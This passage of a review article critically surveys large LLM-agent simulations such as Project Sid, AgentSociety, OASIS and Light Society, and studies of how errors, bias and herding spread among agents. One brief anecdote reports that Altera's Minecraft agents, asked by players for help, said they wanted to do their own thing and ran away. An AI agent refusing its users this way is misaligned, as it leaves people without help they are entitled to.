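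The constituents' obedience is also hard to interpret. Nobody enforced the tax, because Ahn and colleagues left out police to keep the experiment simple. Yang told Mitchell that agents follow laws out of the "common sense" they get from the language model. If so, the experiment shows that a model will usually comply with a rule in its prompt, but it provides little evidence about whether a law would survive among agents who could gain by cheating.

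Altera also publicised a more colourful version, which the technical report leaves out. According to CryptoSlate, one world had a leader modelled on Donald Trump and voted for more police, while another had a leader modelled on Kamala Harris and abolished the death penalty. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about both politicians, so the names alone could have produced these laws.

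### Pranks and pasta

The 500-agent world had six towns with 33 agents each, and about 300 more agents in the countryside. A language model generated the personalities of all the agents except 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. The priests all started in the town of Meadowbrook.

The researchers looked for memes by having a language model summarize the agents' goals into topics, then counting keywords such as "eco", "dance" and "meditation". Agents in the town of Woodhaven often took up environmental themes, while those in Clearwater preferred pranks. Town agents produced more memes per head than rural ones. Ahn and colleagues conclude that memes need a certain population density to spread.

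One run can't establish that, and comparing towns with countryside can't locate a threshold because it covers only two broad levels of density. The towns could have differed by chance, because of the personalities that happened to start there. Woodhaven's interest in ecology may have arisen simply because the agents' memories included the town's name and its location in a forest. One topic on the list was an error rather than a cultural idea. The researchers used the name "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome" for agents' tendency to rely too heavily on a single material.

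The religion was easier to trace because it had a known starting point. Ahn and colleagues counted an agent as a direct convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it had said only "pasta" or "spaghetti". An agent that offered a neighbour spaghetti would therefore count as an indirect convert, and one that told a priest to stop talking about the Spaghetti Monster would count as a direct convert.

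Agents could also move up this scale but never down, so the total number of converts couldn't fall. That partly explains its steady growth over more than two hours. The spread of the words is still good evidence of contact between agents, much like the spread of news about Isabella's party. Few agents would bring up Pastafarianism unprompted, and the researchers recorded where each convert had first heard a keyword. But the spread of the words doesn't establish whether any agent adopted a belief or behaved differently because of it.

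### Prompted, scripted and emergent

Part of each of these results was prompted, meaning that an agent's instructions or memories contained it. Another part was scripted, meaning that the surrounding program made it happen whatever the agents did. The rest may be emergent.

| Result | Prompted | Scripted | Emergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Common goal, list of places, keeping one's subgoal | Frequent updates on what others are doing | Who took which role, and the variety of roles |
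| Taxes | Influencers' opinions and preferred rates | First tax law, payment signals, voting procedure | Constituents' shift toward the influencers' side |
| Religion | The doctrine and the priests' zeal | The priests' starting town | The route by which it spread |
| Memes | Individual personalities | The layout of the towns | Possibly the differences between towns |

Yang also gives an example of emergence from outside these experiments. Altera ran a test world every day, and one day its technology chief logged in and found torches all over the ground. The team traced them to some agents who had gone to the mayor because they couldn't find several villagers. The mayor planned a search party and told his son, a recent convert to Pastafarianism. The son combined the search with a religious event and persuaded others to plant torches so that the missing villagers could find their way home.

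Yang told Mitchell that this was "completely emergent", because the team had only told the priest to spread the religion and the mayor to run the town. So the team had prompted the religion and the mayor's office. It had also prompted the agents' friendliness. "We essentially prompt them to be pro-social," Yang said in the same interview. The agents do seem to have come up with the idea of combining a search with a pasta party. But this happened in one run out of many, and Yang says reruns turn out "pretty different". The team noticed it because it was striking, so it is weak evidence of what such a town usually does.

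Press coverage left out much of this. Tom's Guide's *A company gave 1,000 AI agents access to Minecraft* described agents "left to their own devices" who set up gems as a common currency. According to *MIT Technology Review*, as quoted in Robophilosophy's *Human Stuff from AI Characters*, up to 1,000 agents developed specialist roles with no human input beyond "a nudge through text prompting". In the technical report, those roles appeared in villages of thirty agents. The report has no measurements of a currency or market and doesn't mention the bribing priest.

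Larooij and Törnberg place Project Sid among the studies that take a loose approach to validation, "merely observing the simulated system and claiming that it matches human behavior". This criticism is fair to the claims about civilization but less fair to the experiments on roles and taxes, which included repeated runs and ablations when most such studies relied on a single run. However, those controls tested what Altera's modules contribute, not whether the simulated villages resemble human ones.

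Ahn and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Their agents have no vision and little spatial reasoning, so they can't build together. They also lack strong innate drives, such as survival, curiosity or community, that would push a society to develop. And because the base model learned from human writing, the agents can't show how democracy, money or communication systems would arise without prior knowledge of them.

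### Keeping the society going

Altera also had to intervene to keep its societies active. In BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*, Yang recalls groups of agents that fell into endless loops of polite agreement or chased goals they could never reach. "We needed to introduce things into the society to counter these," Yang says, to keep it from collapsing. Yang doesn't specify which runs had such mechanisms, so it is unclear how much of the order in any village the agents maintained on their own.

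Altera found no simple way to balance agents' pursuit of their own goals with cooperation. It tried to give them steady goals while keeping them attentive to others, but they were often stubborn with members of the public. When players asked for help, an agent told them it wanted to do its own thing and ran away. The company, now called Fundamental Research Labs, has since moved to office software, including an Excel agent meant to follow its user's instructions.

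## 2024–2025: social-science simulators with thousands to a billion agents

Altera's worlds of more than 1,000 agents overloaded their Minecraft server. Researchers who wanted to simulate a city or a social network needed far larger populations. In 2024 and 2025 they presented simulators with over 10,000 agents (AgentSociety), 100,000 (GenSim), a million (OASIS), 8.4 million (AgentTorch) and a billion (Light Society). These systems replace the game with simpler records, such as a map, a set of bank accounts or a table of posts. The language model then becomes the main bottleneck, so most of the engineering goes into calling it in parallel or less often.

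### What a simulated day costs

AgentSociety, a simulated city, is a useful baseline because its agents rely on the model almost constantly. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents with Realistic Environments*, measured about one model call per agent in each round, which covers five simulated minutes. The average call had 348 tokens of input and 62 of output (tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes). A day has 288 rounds, so $N$ agents use

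$$N \times 288 \times (348 + 62) \approx 118{,}000\,N \text{ tokens.}$$

That is 1.2 billion tokens a day for 10,000 agents and 118 billion for a million. Zhang and colleagues ran 30,000 agents on 24 GPUs, the processors that run language models. Their fastest setup at that size took 252 seconds per round, slightly less than the five minutes each round represented. At the same speed per agent, simulating one day with a million agents would take four weeks.

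The table shows how much the methods described below could save on that million-agent day, if every call were the same length.

| Method | Model calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent, every round | 288 million | 118 billion |
| 1,000 types of agent, 20 calls per type per round | 5.8 million | 2.4 billion |
| 1% of agents wake each round | 2.9 million | 1.2 billion |
| Small model trained on 400,000 answers | 400,000, once | 0.16 billion |

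The 1% and the 400,000 come from OASIS and Light Society. The numbers for types of agent are only illustrative.

### Parallel calls

A simulator that waits for each answer before sending the next request leaves most of its hardware idle. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by dividing its agents into groups, each of which can have many requests open at once. In a test with 10,000 agents, a round took 5,681 seconds on average with 8 groups and 459 seconds with 32. The number of model calls was about 54,000 in both cases, so running calls in parallel shortens a round without reducing token use.

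*GenSim* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) ran 100,000 agents in parallel on eight GPUs. One round took 50 minutes in a simulated recommendation service and more than four hours in a simulated job market. GenSim also has a "script mode", in which the model writes a whole conversation, such as one between a doctor and a teacher, in one call. This needs fewer calls than generating each turn separately, but the doctor and the teacher are characters in one text instead of two agents responding to each other.

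Tang and colleagues argue that small simulations are unreliable. They had a model predict users' film ratings on samples of 3,200 to 3.2 million user-film pairs, and repeated each test ten times. Results varied less in larger samples, as they would for any independent predictions. The simulated users never interacted, so the test supports using large samples but doesn't show that a large society behaves differently from a small one.

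### Waking a few agents at a time

Most members of a social network are inactive at any given moment. OASIS, which simulates X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit, therefore gives each agent a probability of becoming active in each hour of the day. Only active agents see posts and choose an action, such as liking, reposting or doing nothing.

The largest run in *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated 196 core users with many followers and a million ordinary users. It had 60 steps of three simulated minutes each and took up to a week on 24 GPUs. Each ordinary user had a 1% chance of being activated at each step, which gives about 600,000 turns in total. The probability that a given user was never activated is $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$, so only about 45% of the million ever took a turn, and those that did averaged 1.3 turns.

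### One call for many similar agents

In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024) use AgentTorch to simulate the COVID-19 pandemic among 8.4 million New Yorkers. They query a language model about types of people, which they call archetypes, instead of individuals. Their prompt describes a person's age, gender, region and income, the number of new local cases, the months since the pandemic began and any stimulus payment. They then ask whether this person would isolate at home and whether they would work.

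The program asks the same question $M$ times and uses the share of "yes" answers as a probability:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \xi_j$$

Here $\xi_j$ is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no". If seven of ten answers are "yes", each simulated New Yorker of that type has a 70% chance of isolating, and a random draw decides whether that person does. With $K$ types and $A$ possible actions, the program needs $K \times A$ such estimates, however many people it simulates.

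People of the same type can therefore act differently, but only by chance, and none of them can stay at home because of something a neighbour said. The agents still affect one another through the disease. A conventional epidemic model spreads infections through household, workplace and other contacts, and later prompts include the resulting case numbers. OpenCity, a city simulator described in *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025), also groups agents with similar profiles and simulates them in batches.

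### Small models in place of large ones

Light Society is the largest of these simulators. Guan, He and colleagues (2025) used it in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* to study how opinions spread about statements such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment". Each agent agrees, disagrees or is neutral. In every round, 1% of the best-connected agents try to influence their neighbours.

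For each topic, Gemini 2.0 Flash first answered about 400,000 questions about what a person with a certain profile and opinion would think after hearing from another person. The profiles came from 10,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, and an average of 100,000 agents shared each one. The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate Gemini's answers, then used it to fill in a table with an answer for each of the 900 million combinations of speaker, listener and their two opinions. During the billion-agent run, the program looked up answers in this table and never called a language model.

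The small model imitates Gemini imperfectly. On the unemployment statement, its rate of opinion change differed from Gemini's by 8.6 percentage points. Guan and colleagues also ran a network of 10,000 agents with the small model making none, some or all of the decisions, and the opinion curves had similar shapes in each case.

Five repeats of the billion-agent run differed by less than 0.01%. This agreement is a sign of precision rather than accuracy, because all five used the same table and averaged over a billion agents. Switching conversations about short videos from Chinese to French made a much larger difference, lowering the share of listeners who changed their minds from 30% to 25%. Guan and colleagues advise treating the results as hypotheses about real societies.

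Such a stand-in also generally has to be retrained for a new topic, population or language model. *APS* (2026) adapted Light Society's method to simulate 10 million agents, but first needed 8 million model calls from a full run with a million agents. Other researchers replace agents with a few fitted curves, as in the re-creation of Smallville's party.

### Population size and number of decisions

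The stated population can be far larger than the number of separate decisions a language model makes.

| Simulator | Stated population | What the language model decided |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSociety | 10,000 | About 2.9 million steps in a simulated day |
| GenSim | 100,000 | Agents' actions, timed over single rounds |
| OASIS | 1 million | About 600,000 turns in three simulated hours |
| AgentTorch | 8.4 million | Probabilities for each type of person |
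| Light Society | 1 billion | About 400,000 answers per topic, before the run |

A day with 10,000 agents in AgentSociety involves more model decisions than OASIS's run with a million agents, which involved more than Light Society's simulation of one topic with a billion. Making so few decisions per agent may be acceptable in a study of average opinion, but it is a bigger problem for claims of emergence, because an agent that consists of a profile number and one of three opinions can't propose a compromise or start a rumour.

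Contact between agents can be rare even when each has its own model calls. Piao and colleagues report about 5 million interactions in their 10,000-agent simulation, or 492 per agent per day. Of these, 466 were requests for information from the simulated city, and only 9 were messages to other agents.

### AgentSociety: basic income, a hurricane and green travel

AgentSociety's agents have needs, emotions, jobs and friends. Ordinary programs handle traffic, wages, taxes and interest, so an agent can't take a route that doesn't exist. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this helps, using movement data from 169 Beijing residents. Agents matched the residents' travel patterns much better when they used the simulated city than when a language model made up their destinations and distances.

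Piao and colleagues published a revised version of their study in the journal *iFuture* in July 2026. It includes several social experiments, some with far fewer than 10,000 agents.

The universal basic income experiment compared two simulations based on the population of Texas cities that had tried the policy. In one, every agent received $1,000 a month from step 96 onward. Over the next 24 steps, these agents consumed more than those in the other simulation and had lower scores on a standard depression questionnaire. The paper describes these results as similar to those of the real experiment in Texas.

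The comparison covers the direction of the effects but not their size. The finding that agents with more money spend more is unsurprising, and the base model's training text may have included reports of basic-income trials. The simulated economy also has no unemployment or wage negotiation, which limits its use for studying how basic income affects work, one of the main disputes over the policy.

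The hurricane experiment can be compared more closely with human behavior. It simulated 1,000 agents in Columbia, South Carolina, during Hurricane Dorian in 2019. The agents had profiles based on local demographics and received regular weather updates. Before the storm, 70–90% of them travelled each day. The share fell to about 30% when the storm arrived, then recovered. Over nine days, the agents' trips followed roughly the same curve as mobile location data from SafeGraph, although the size and speed of their response differed somewhat at the storm's peak.

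Both curves are normalized, so only the shape of the change can be compared, not the number of trips. A simple rule that keeps most agents at home during a storm warning might produce the same dip, and so might 1,000 isolated agents that receive the same warnings. The three days the paper labels as landfall, 31 August to 2 September, were also Labor Day weekend, which could explain part of the dip in the real data. The experiment is decent evidence that agents respond sensibly to weather reports, but weak evidence about how they behave as a society. There are also wider doubts about whether matching a trend validates a simulation.

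In a third experiment, six invited research teams tried to promote low-carbon travel among 200 agents in a simulated Beijing. On the first day, the teams could talk to residents, put up posters or broadcast announcements, within a fixed budget. On the second day, all six populations had greener attitudes and lower travel emissions than the baseline. Messages about personal moral duty generally worked better than messages about what others expect. The baseline was also simulated, so the experiment did not test whether real residents would respond this way.

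### OASIS: reposts, extreme opinions and herding

Yang and colleagues compared OASIS with 198 real cases of posts spreading on Twitter, each involving 100 to 700 users. They built agents from the users' profiles, past posts and follower networks, all driven by the small model Llama 3 8B, and simulated the first 150 minutes after each post. They then measured how many users spread the post, how long the longest chain of reposts was, and how many users the widest level of the chain contained. The error for each measure is

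$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{y_{\text{real}}^{\,n}} \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(y_{\text{sim}}^{\,i} - y_{\text{real}}^{\,i}\right)^2}$$

where $y^i$ is its value at minute $i$ and $n$ is the last minute. The average was about 30%. If a real post had reached 100 users by the end, the simulation would typically be off by about 30 users along the way.

OASIS showed no clear bias in the number of users involved or the width of the spread, but its chains were too short because posts spread mainly from popular accounts directly to their followers, and too rarely from one ordinary user to the next. The fit also depended heavily on the recommender system and activity hours that the researchers supplied. Without the recommender system, most posts soon stopped spreading. The error grew when every agent was always active instead of following real users' hours.

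In the polarization experiment, the 196 core users discussed whether a successful novelist should risk her time on a more ambitious book. Prompts gave the agents cautious initial views. Every ten steps, the researchers asked each agent for advice, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answer was more extreme than the original one. Answers became more extreme over 80 steps, especially with a version of the agents' model without safety training. Human groups are known to polarize this way, but Yang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. They also had no baseline of agents answering in isolation, so repeated questioning could have contributed to the shift.

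AgentSociety tested a similar question with a better control. When agents discussed gun control freely, 39% became more polarized, compared with 52% when they received only messages they agreed with. Of those that received only opposing messages, 89% became more moderate and 11% switched sides, so none held its position, which is hard to imagine among human voters. Smallville's residents also yielded easily to suggestions.

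The herding experiment repeated a 2013 study in which Lev Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave comments on a website an initial like or dislike and recorded how later users voted. Yang and colleagues used 3,600 agents and 116,932 real Reddit comments. Agents and humans behaved similarly after an initial like. After an initial dislike, humans tended to correct it with likes, while agents tended to add dislikes or give fewer likes. This is one of the platform's most useful results because the human experiment provides a clear standard for judging the agents.

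### What changed with more agents

Yang and colleagues also repeated the novelist discussion with 196, 10,196 and 100,196 agents, questioning the same 196 core users each time. Their advice became more varied when the population grew from 196 to 10,196, and a language model rated it more helpful at each larger size. Because the same agents were measured every time, this is a fairly good test of whether a larger population affects its members. But the judge used criteria written for AI assistants, including politeness and depth of explanation, so the higher ratings may partly reflect longer and more polished answers.

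In another test, agents commented on false statements, for example that the Battle of France took place in Seattle. With 100 agents, an initial like or dislike made no visible difference, but with 10,000, posts that started with a dislike drew clearly more disagreement. Yang and colleagues conclude that the herd effect grows with the population and that large groups guide agents toward self-correction.

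A simpler explanation may be that a small effect was much easier to detect in the larger run, where the researchers had about a hundred times as many comments to average. Agents in that run didn't see noticeably more comments under any one post, because the number of posts grew with the population, from 219 to 21,919, and each post received about two comments at either size.

The same caution applies to Light Society's trust game, in which one agent decides how much money to send to another. Guan and colleagues found that the gap between younger and older agents became clearer as the population grew. But more pairs of players give a more precise average even if no pair affects another.

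The million-agent OASIS run tested how four true news stories and four false ones spread. On every topic, agents wrote more posts related to the false story. But the false versions made more dramatic claims and ended in hashtags, while the true ones read like ordinary news, so the wording may have mattered more than whether the stories were true.

### Agents based on 1,052 real people

Most of these simulators describe their agents with demographic facts such as age, gender and education. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how well such descriptions represent individuals. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 US adults, asking about their life stories and views on society. They also completed surveys, economic games and experiments. In the revised version, Claude Opus 5.5 receives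 information about one participant and predicts their answers to questions it has not seen them answer.

The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
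| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using demographic facts was barely better than guessing the most common answer every time. Interviews helped considerably. An earlier version of the study reported 85% for interviews, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure was measured relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, and was not the share of answers that were correct.

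The extra information did not improve predictions in economic games played for real money, where the simulated people behaved more rationally than the real ones. Demographic prompts also made the simulated sample too uniform, tied attitudes too closely to ideology and exaggerated the effects of experimental treatments. Using interviews and surveys together reduced most of these distortions by about half. Exaggerated treatment effects are a particular concern for policy simulations, because they could make a basic income or a poster campaign look more effective than it would be among real people.

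The study tested simulated people individually, not as a society. They never talked to one another, so they had no conversations to remember or be persuaded by. A set of agents could match all 1,052 participants on the survey and still give in too easily in an argument. Testing for that would require putting the real participants into discussions and comparing how their opinions changed with how their simulated counterparts' opinions changed.

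## 2024–2026: how errors spread through agent populations

Agents that give in easily to one another can also pick up one another's mistakes. In *Project Sid*, for example, Bob may plan around a pickaxe that Abby promised but never gave him.

Suppose Bob's program stores the mistake as "Abby gave me a pickaxe", and his plan for the next day again includes mining. Bob tells Carla that iron is on its way, so she stops looking for a substitute. Carla writes on the village notice board that there will be iron by evening, and a blacksmith who has never met Abby or Bob builds a furnace. The error has now spread through an agent's memory, a conversation and a shared record.

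### Memory, conversation and records

An agent can also mislead itself. In another example from *Project Sid*, someone asks a villager what he is eating, and he answers "a bagel" although he has no food. His answer goes into later prompts, so he stops looking for something to eat. Altera gave both examples as illustrations and did not measure how often such errors happen.

*MemDoctor* (2026) measured how errors spread through memory by inserting them into the records of a Qwen-based agent. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distorted records were still in memory, and 97% of the resulting wrong answers cited them. Distorted records raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or images supported the right answer.

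Stored errors can also produce new ones. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a driving agent that retrieves its past decisions as examples. If an example is wrong, the agent may copy the mistake, and the program then stores the new decision as another example. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) adds that an error can shape an agent's later experience, which the agent then summarizes. Deleting the original record may then not be enough to remove the error's effects.

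Agents spread errors to one another in conversation. An error in a shared record can reach agents long after the conversation is over, with no sign of where it came from. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes how agents can remember a false claim and republish it on a simulated web. Other agents then use these copies as evidence, even after the original source is gone.

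### When an error grows

An error grows if each agent that holds it passes it on, on average, to more than one other agent before someone corrects it. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for diseases. In its simplest form, the number of agents that each mistaken agent misleads is

$$R = c \times p \times d$$

where $c$ is the number of new listeners per day, $p$ is the chance that a listener adopts the claim, and $d$ is the number of days until correction. If Bob tells five agents a day, each believes him with probability 0.1, and he takes four days to notice his mistake, then $R = 5 \times 0.1 \times 4 = 2$. Two agents mislead four, four mislead eight, and the tenth step adds about a thousand more if the population is large enough. Halving the correction time to two days brings $R$ down to the threshold of 1, where each mistaken agent only replaces itself. At $R = 0.5$, a mistake reaches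 an average of two agents in total, including the one that made it.

The formula for $R$ does not include population size, so a larger population raises $R$ only if it gives each agent more listeners or delays correction. A village of 1,000 has the same $R$ as a village of 100 if residents of both talk to five others a day, although an error can eventually reach more agents in the larger village. A notice board can give each agent more listeners as the village grows, because everyone may read it.

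An error above the threshold may still not reach everyone. If corrected agents can fall for the claim again, the share of agents who believe it levels off at $1 - 1/R$ in the simplest model, or half the population when $R = 2$. *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) reports such a plateau for alarm rather than false claims. In small simulated crowds, alarm spread from a few agents and then settled at a steady level above zero. Whether it spread at all depended partly on the base model.

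*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) estimated $R$ for factual errors. Six agents running on three different models answered 1,317 questions and read one another's answers over five rounds. Without planted errors, $R$ was well below 1, so false claims died out. With planted errors, $R$ rose from 0.89 in groups of three to 1.31 in groups of twelve, and the share of false claims rose from 9.4% to 15.7%.

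This is direct evidence that errors can spread more in larger groups, but it covers only planted falsehoods in groups of up to twelve agents. Jamshidi used a formula to estimate each agent's chance of adopting another's claims and added up these chances to get $R$, rather than counting who picked up which claim. Because $R$ is a sum, it tends to rise as agents gain more contacts. The study's tables also give inconsistent values of $R$ for runs without planted errors, 0.34 in one place and 0.04 in another.

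### The chance of adoption is not fixed

The simple formula assumes that every listener adopts a claim with the same probability. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested how this probability changes with an agent's surroundings. Each network had 1,000 agents, all driven by a small Mistral model. An agent saw a political post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, then decided whether to share it too.

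When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of its 100 contacts had shared it, the agent did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The fraction was the same, so measurements from one group size can give badly wrong predictions for another.

A post can spread widely from very few agents only if seeing one contact share it is often enough to persuade an agent to share it too. When one of their three contacts shared a post, agents shared the one about gun rights 82% of the time and each of the other three at most 23% of the time. In a sparse network where agents had two contacts on average, the gun-rights post reached 73% of agents when only about 1.6% started out sharing it. The reach of the other posts grew gradually with the number of agents who started out sharing them. A mistake that agents usually ignore when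 one contact repeats it may therefore still spread once several agents repeat it.

These posts were opinions, and the agents were prompted to maximize engagement, so agents that are trying to be accurate may behave differently. But the experiment is a good test of the method. Baumann and Starnini used single agents' measured responses to predict how far posts would spread in full populations, and the predictions mostly matched the observed spread.

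How far an error spreads also depends on which agent makes it and how early it is corrected. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found that false claims spread faster and further from well-connected agents than from agents at the edge of the network, whose claims often did not spread at all. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), preventing a population from adopting a belief was easier than dislodging the belief afterward.

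### Distortion and bias

Claims can also change as agents pass them on. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that texts lost more information when they went through longer chains of translations. Adding languages or models often made the loss worse.

Some of these changes have a consistent direction. When models repeatedly paraphrased medical texts in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a growing share of the results sounded more certain than the source, while the share that sounded less certain did not grow. A report that a drug may help could thus become a report that it does, without any agent inventing a fact.

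*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) points out that experiments of this kind often instruct agents to pass on a message as accurately as possible, which could make the message look more stable than it would be in ordinary conversation.

Social bias can build up in a similar way. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) arranged up to seven agents in chains and other layouts, and the last agent's output was significantly more biased than the first's. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025), communication could spread stereotypes to more than 80% of agents and amplify them more than threefold. These are worst-case figures, so they are a poor guide to the average conversation.

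### A popularity count as a shared record

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled test of shared records. The test used 168,480 agents across 13 models, but at most 720 of them could influence one another. Each agent chose four songs from a list of 48 newly generated ones, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend.

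For each model, the researchers ran 16 separate worlds of 720 agents. Agents saw how many earlier agents in their world had recommended each song, and in half of the worlds the program also sorted the list by this count. Another 1,440 agents saw no counts and served as a baseline.

The counts shifted every model's recommendations away from its baseline, and identical worlds ended up with different favourites. In the worlds with sorted lists, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than the baseline did, for all 13 models. Hundreds of later agents followed these few early choices, which were partly due to chance.

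Hashemi and colleagues compared these results with a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. The human groups moved back toward independent judgement in 15 of 16 worlds. The agents showed no consistent correction, and with sorted lists their average change was close to zero. The comparison is rough because people listened to music while agents read lyrics. More capable models generally followed the counts less, but when the list was sorted, GPT-5 still strayed from its baseline about as far as people did.

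The experiment measures how far a record distorts a group's judgement, but not whether agents come to believe something untrue, since a song recommendation can't be false. It also can't show the effect of population size, because every world with visible counts had 720 agents.

Hashemi and Macy (2026) studied an even larger population in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysing seven million posts and interactions by 32,000 agents on the social network Chirper.ai. They found signs of social influence, but they studied toxic language and political leanings rather than factual errors.

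| Study | Agents in contact | What could spread | Effect of population size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamshidi | 3 to 12 | Planted false claims | Estimated $R$ rose from 0.89 to 1.31 |
| Hashemi and colleagues | 720 per world | Song recommendations | Not tested |
| Baumann and Starnini | 1,000 per network | Political posts | Not tested |
| Hashemi and Macy | 32,000 on one platform | Toxic language, political leanings | One platform only |

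The studies with hundreds or thousands of agents did not track factual errors, and the one study that varied group size used at most twelve agents. Any estimate of how fast an accidental error would spread among a thousand agents is therefore an extrapolation.

### Why copies correct each other poorly

One might expect a large population to catch its own mistakes, since more agents can look for them. This works if different agents make different mistakes. Suppose $N$ agents estimate a number, their errors average out to zero, and each error has variance $\sigma^2$. If the average correlation between two agents' errors is $\rho$, the variance of the group's mean error is

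$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

For independent agents it would be $\sigma^2/N$. The group is therefore worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent judgements. At $\rho = 0.3$, ten agents are worth 2.7 and 1,000 agents are worth 3.3. However many agents join, the value never exceeds $1/\rho$. The last 990 agents in this example add less than one independent judgement between them.

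The measured correlation between the errors of copies of one model can be much higher than 0.3. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers to two-choice questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten agents gave about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Markets of 5 to 40 agents were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70% of the time.

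Preference optimization, a stage of training that steers a model toward answers people prefer, seems to be part of the reason agents' errors are correlated. In one model, it alone raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. In another test, giving agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44. Agents built on different base models still had a correlation of about 0.40, which made ten of them worth only about two independent agents. The test questions target common misconceptions, so the correlations may be lower on other subjects.

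Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) explain this in more detail in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions that require rough estimates. They split the error in each answer into the model's average error on that question and the random variation around that average. For example, if a model typically overestimates the number of piano tuners in a city tenfold, averaging thirty of its answers removes the random variation but keeps the tenfold error.

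Shared error accounted for about 91% of the variation in a typical model's errors. Using a team of thirty copies instead of a single agent reduced error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies' answers had been independent and unbiased on every question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The agents gave these answers before communicating, so keeping them apart would not have solved the problem.

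Three rounds of debate reduced disagreement within teams by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged. Agents that revised their answers alone did at least as well as those that debated. Someone who saw only the final answers might take this agreement as evidence that the answers were correct.

Mixtures of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of the same models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. These models were fairly small. Larger ones may make fewer errors, but their remaining errors may still overlap, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar mistakes among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Agents that read the same document can also share its mistakes. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) accounts for this limit mathematically, along with the errors of a common base model.

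### When discussion and checking help

Discussion can still remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), two or three agents answered a question in turn, each with access to the earlier answers. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents seem to have lost some correct content while removing doubtful claims.

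Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, compared discussion with a simple vote. They gave one, two or all three agents in a group a misleading passage, which the agents took for ordinary background information. As a baseline, the same number of agents read the passage but voted without discussion.

With one misinformed agent, discussion was no better than the vote. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse, because the misinformed agent persuaded others who would have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, discussion was up to 24 points better than the vote, though one of the three models benefited only on some tasks. Discussion helped most when the initial majority was likely to be wrong. A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable also recovered up to 18 points under voting.

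Correct information sometimes spread better than false information. On common-sense questions, giving a true passage to one of three agents produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent caused only 25% to 28% of the harm of giving it to all. The difference was smaller on factual questions, where one model showed no difference.

A check is more useful if it relies on something other than the agents' opinions. Whether Bob has a pickaxe is easy to check, because the game keeps an inventory. In Jamshidi's experiments with planted errors, external verification was the most effective single defence, reducing the rate of false claims from 11.8% to 8.9%. Giving unreliable agents less weight reduced it to 9.7%, and excluding them reduced it to 10.4%. All three together reduced it to 7.2%.

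The checker has to be both accurate and independent. When Jamshidi randomly altered 20% of the verifier's decisions, $R$ stayed just below 1, but at 30% it rose above 1. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) added a conventional statistical predictor to a group of agents. The predictor greatly reduced bias when only one agent was biased, but helped less when all of them were, because disagreements then went to a judge that was also biased.

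## 2024–2026: how large groups of agents reach agreement

When copies of a model agree on a fact, their agreement adds little evidence that the fact is true. But some choices, such as which file format to share, have no right answer, and it matters mainly that everyone makes the same one. Social scientists call such a shared choice a convention. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether agents can settle on conventions without a leader, and how group size affects this. In some experiments each agent deals with one partner at a time, while in others each agent sees everyone's choice at once. The two kinds of experiment suggest opposite effects of group size.

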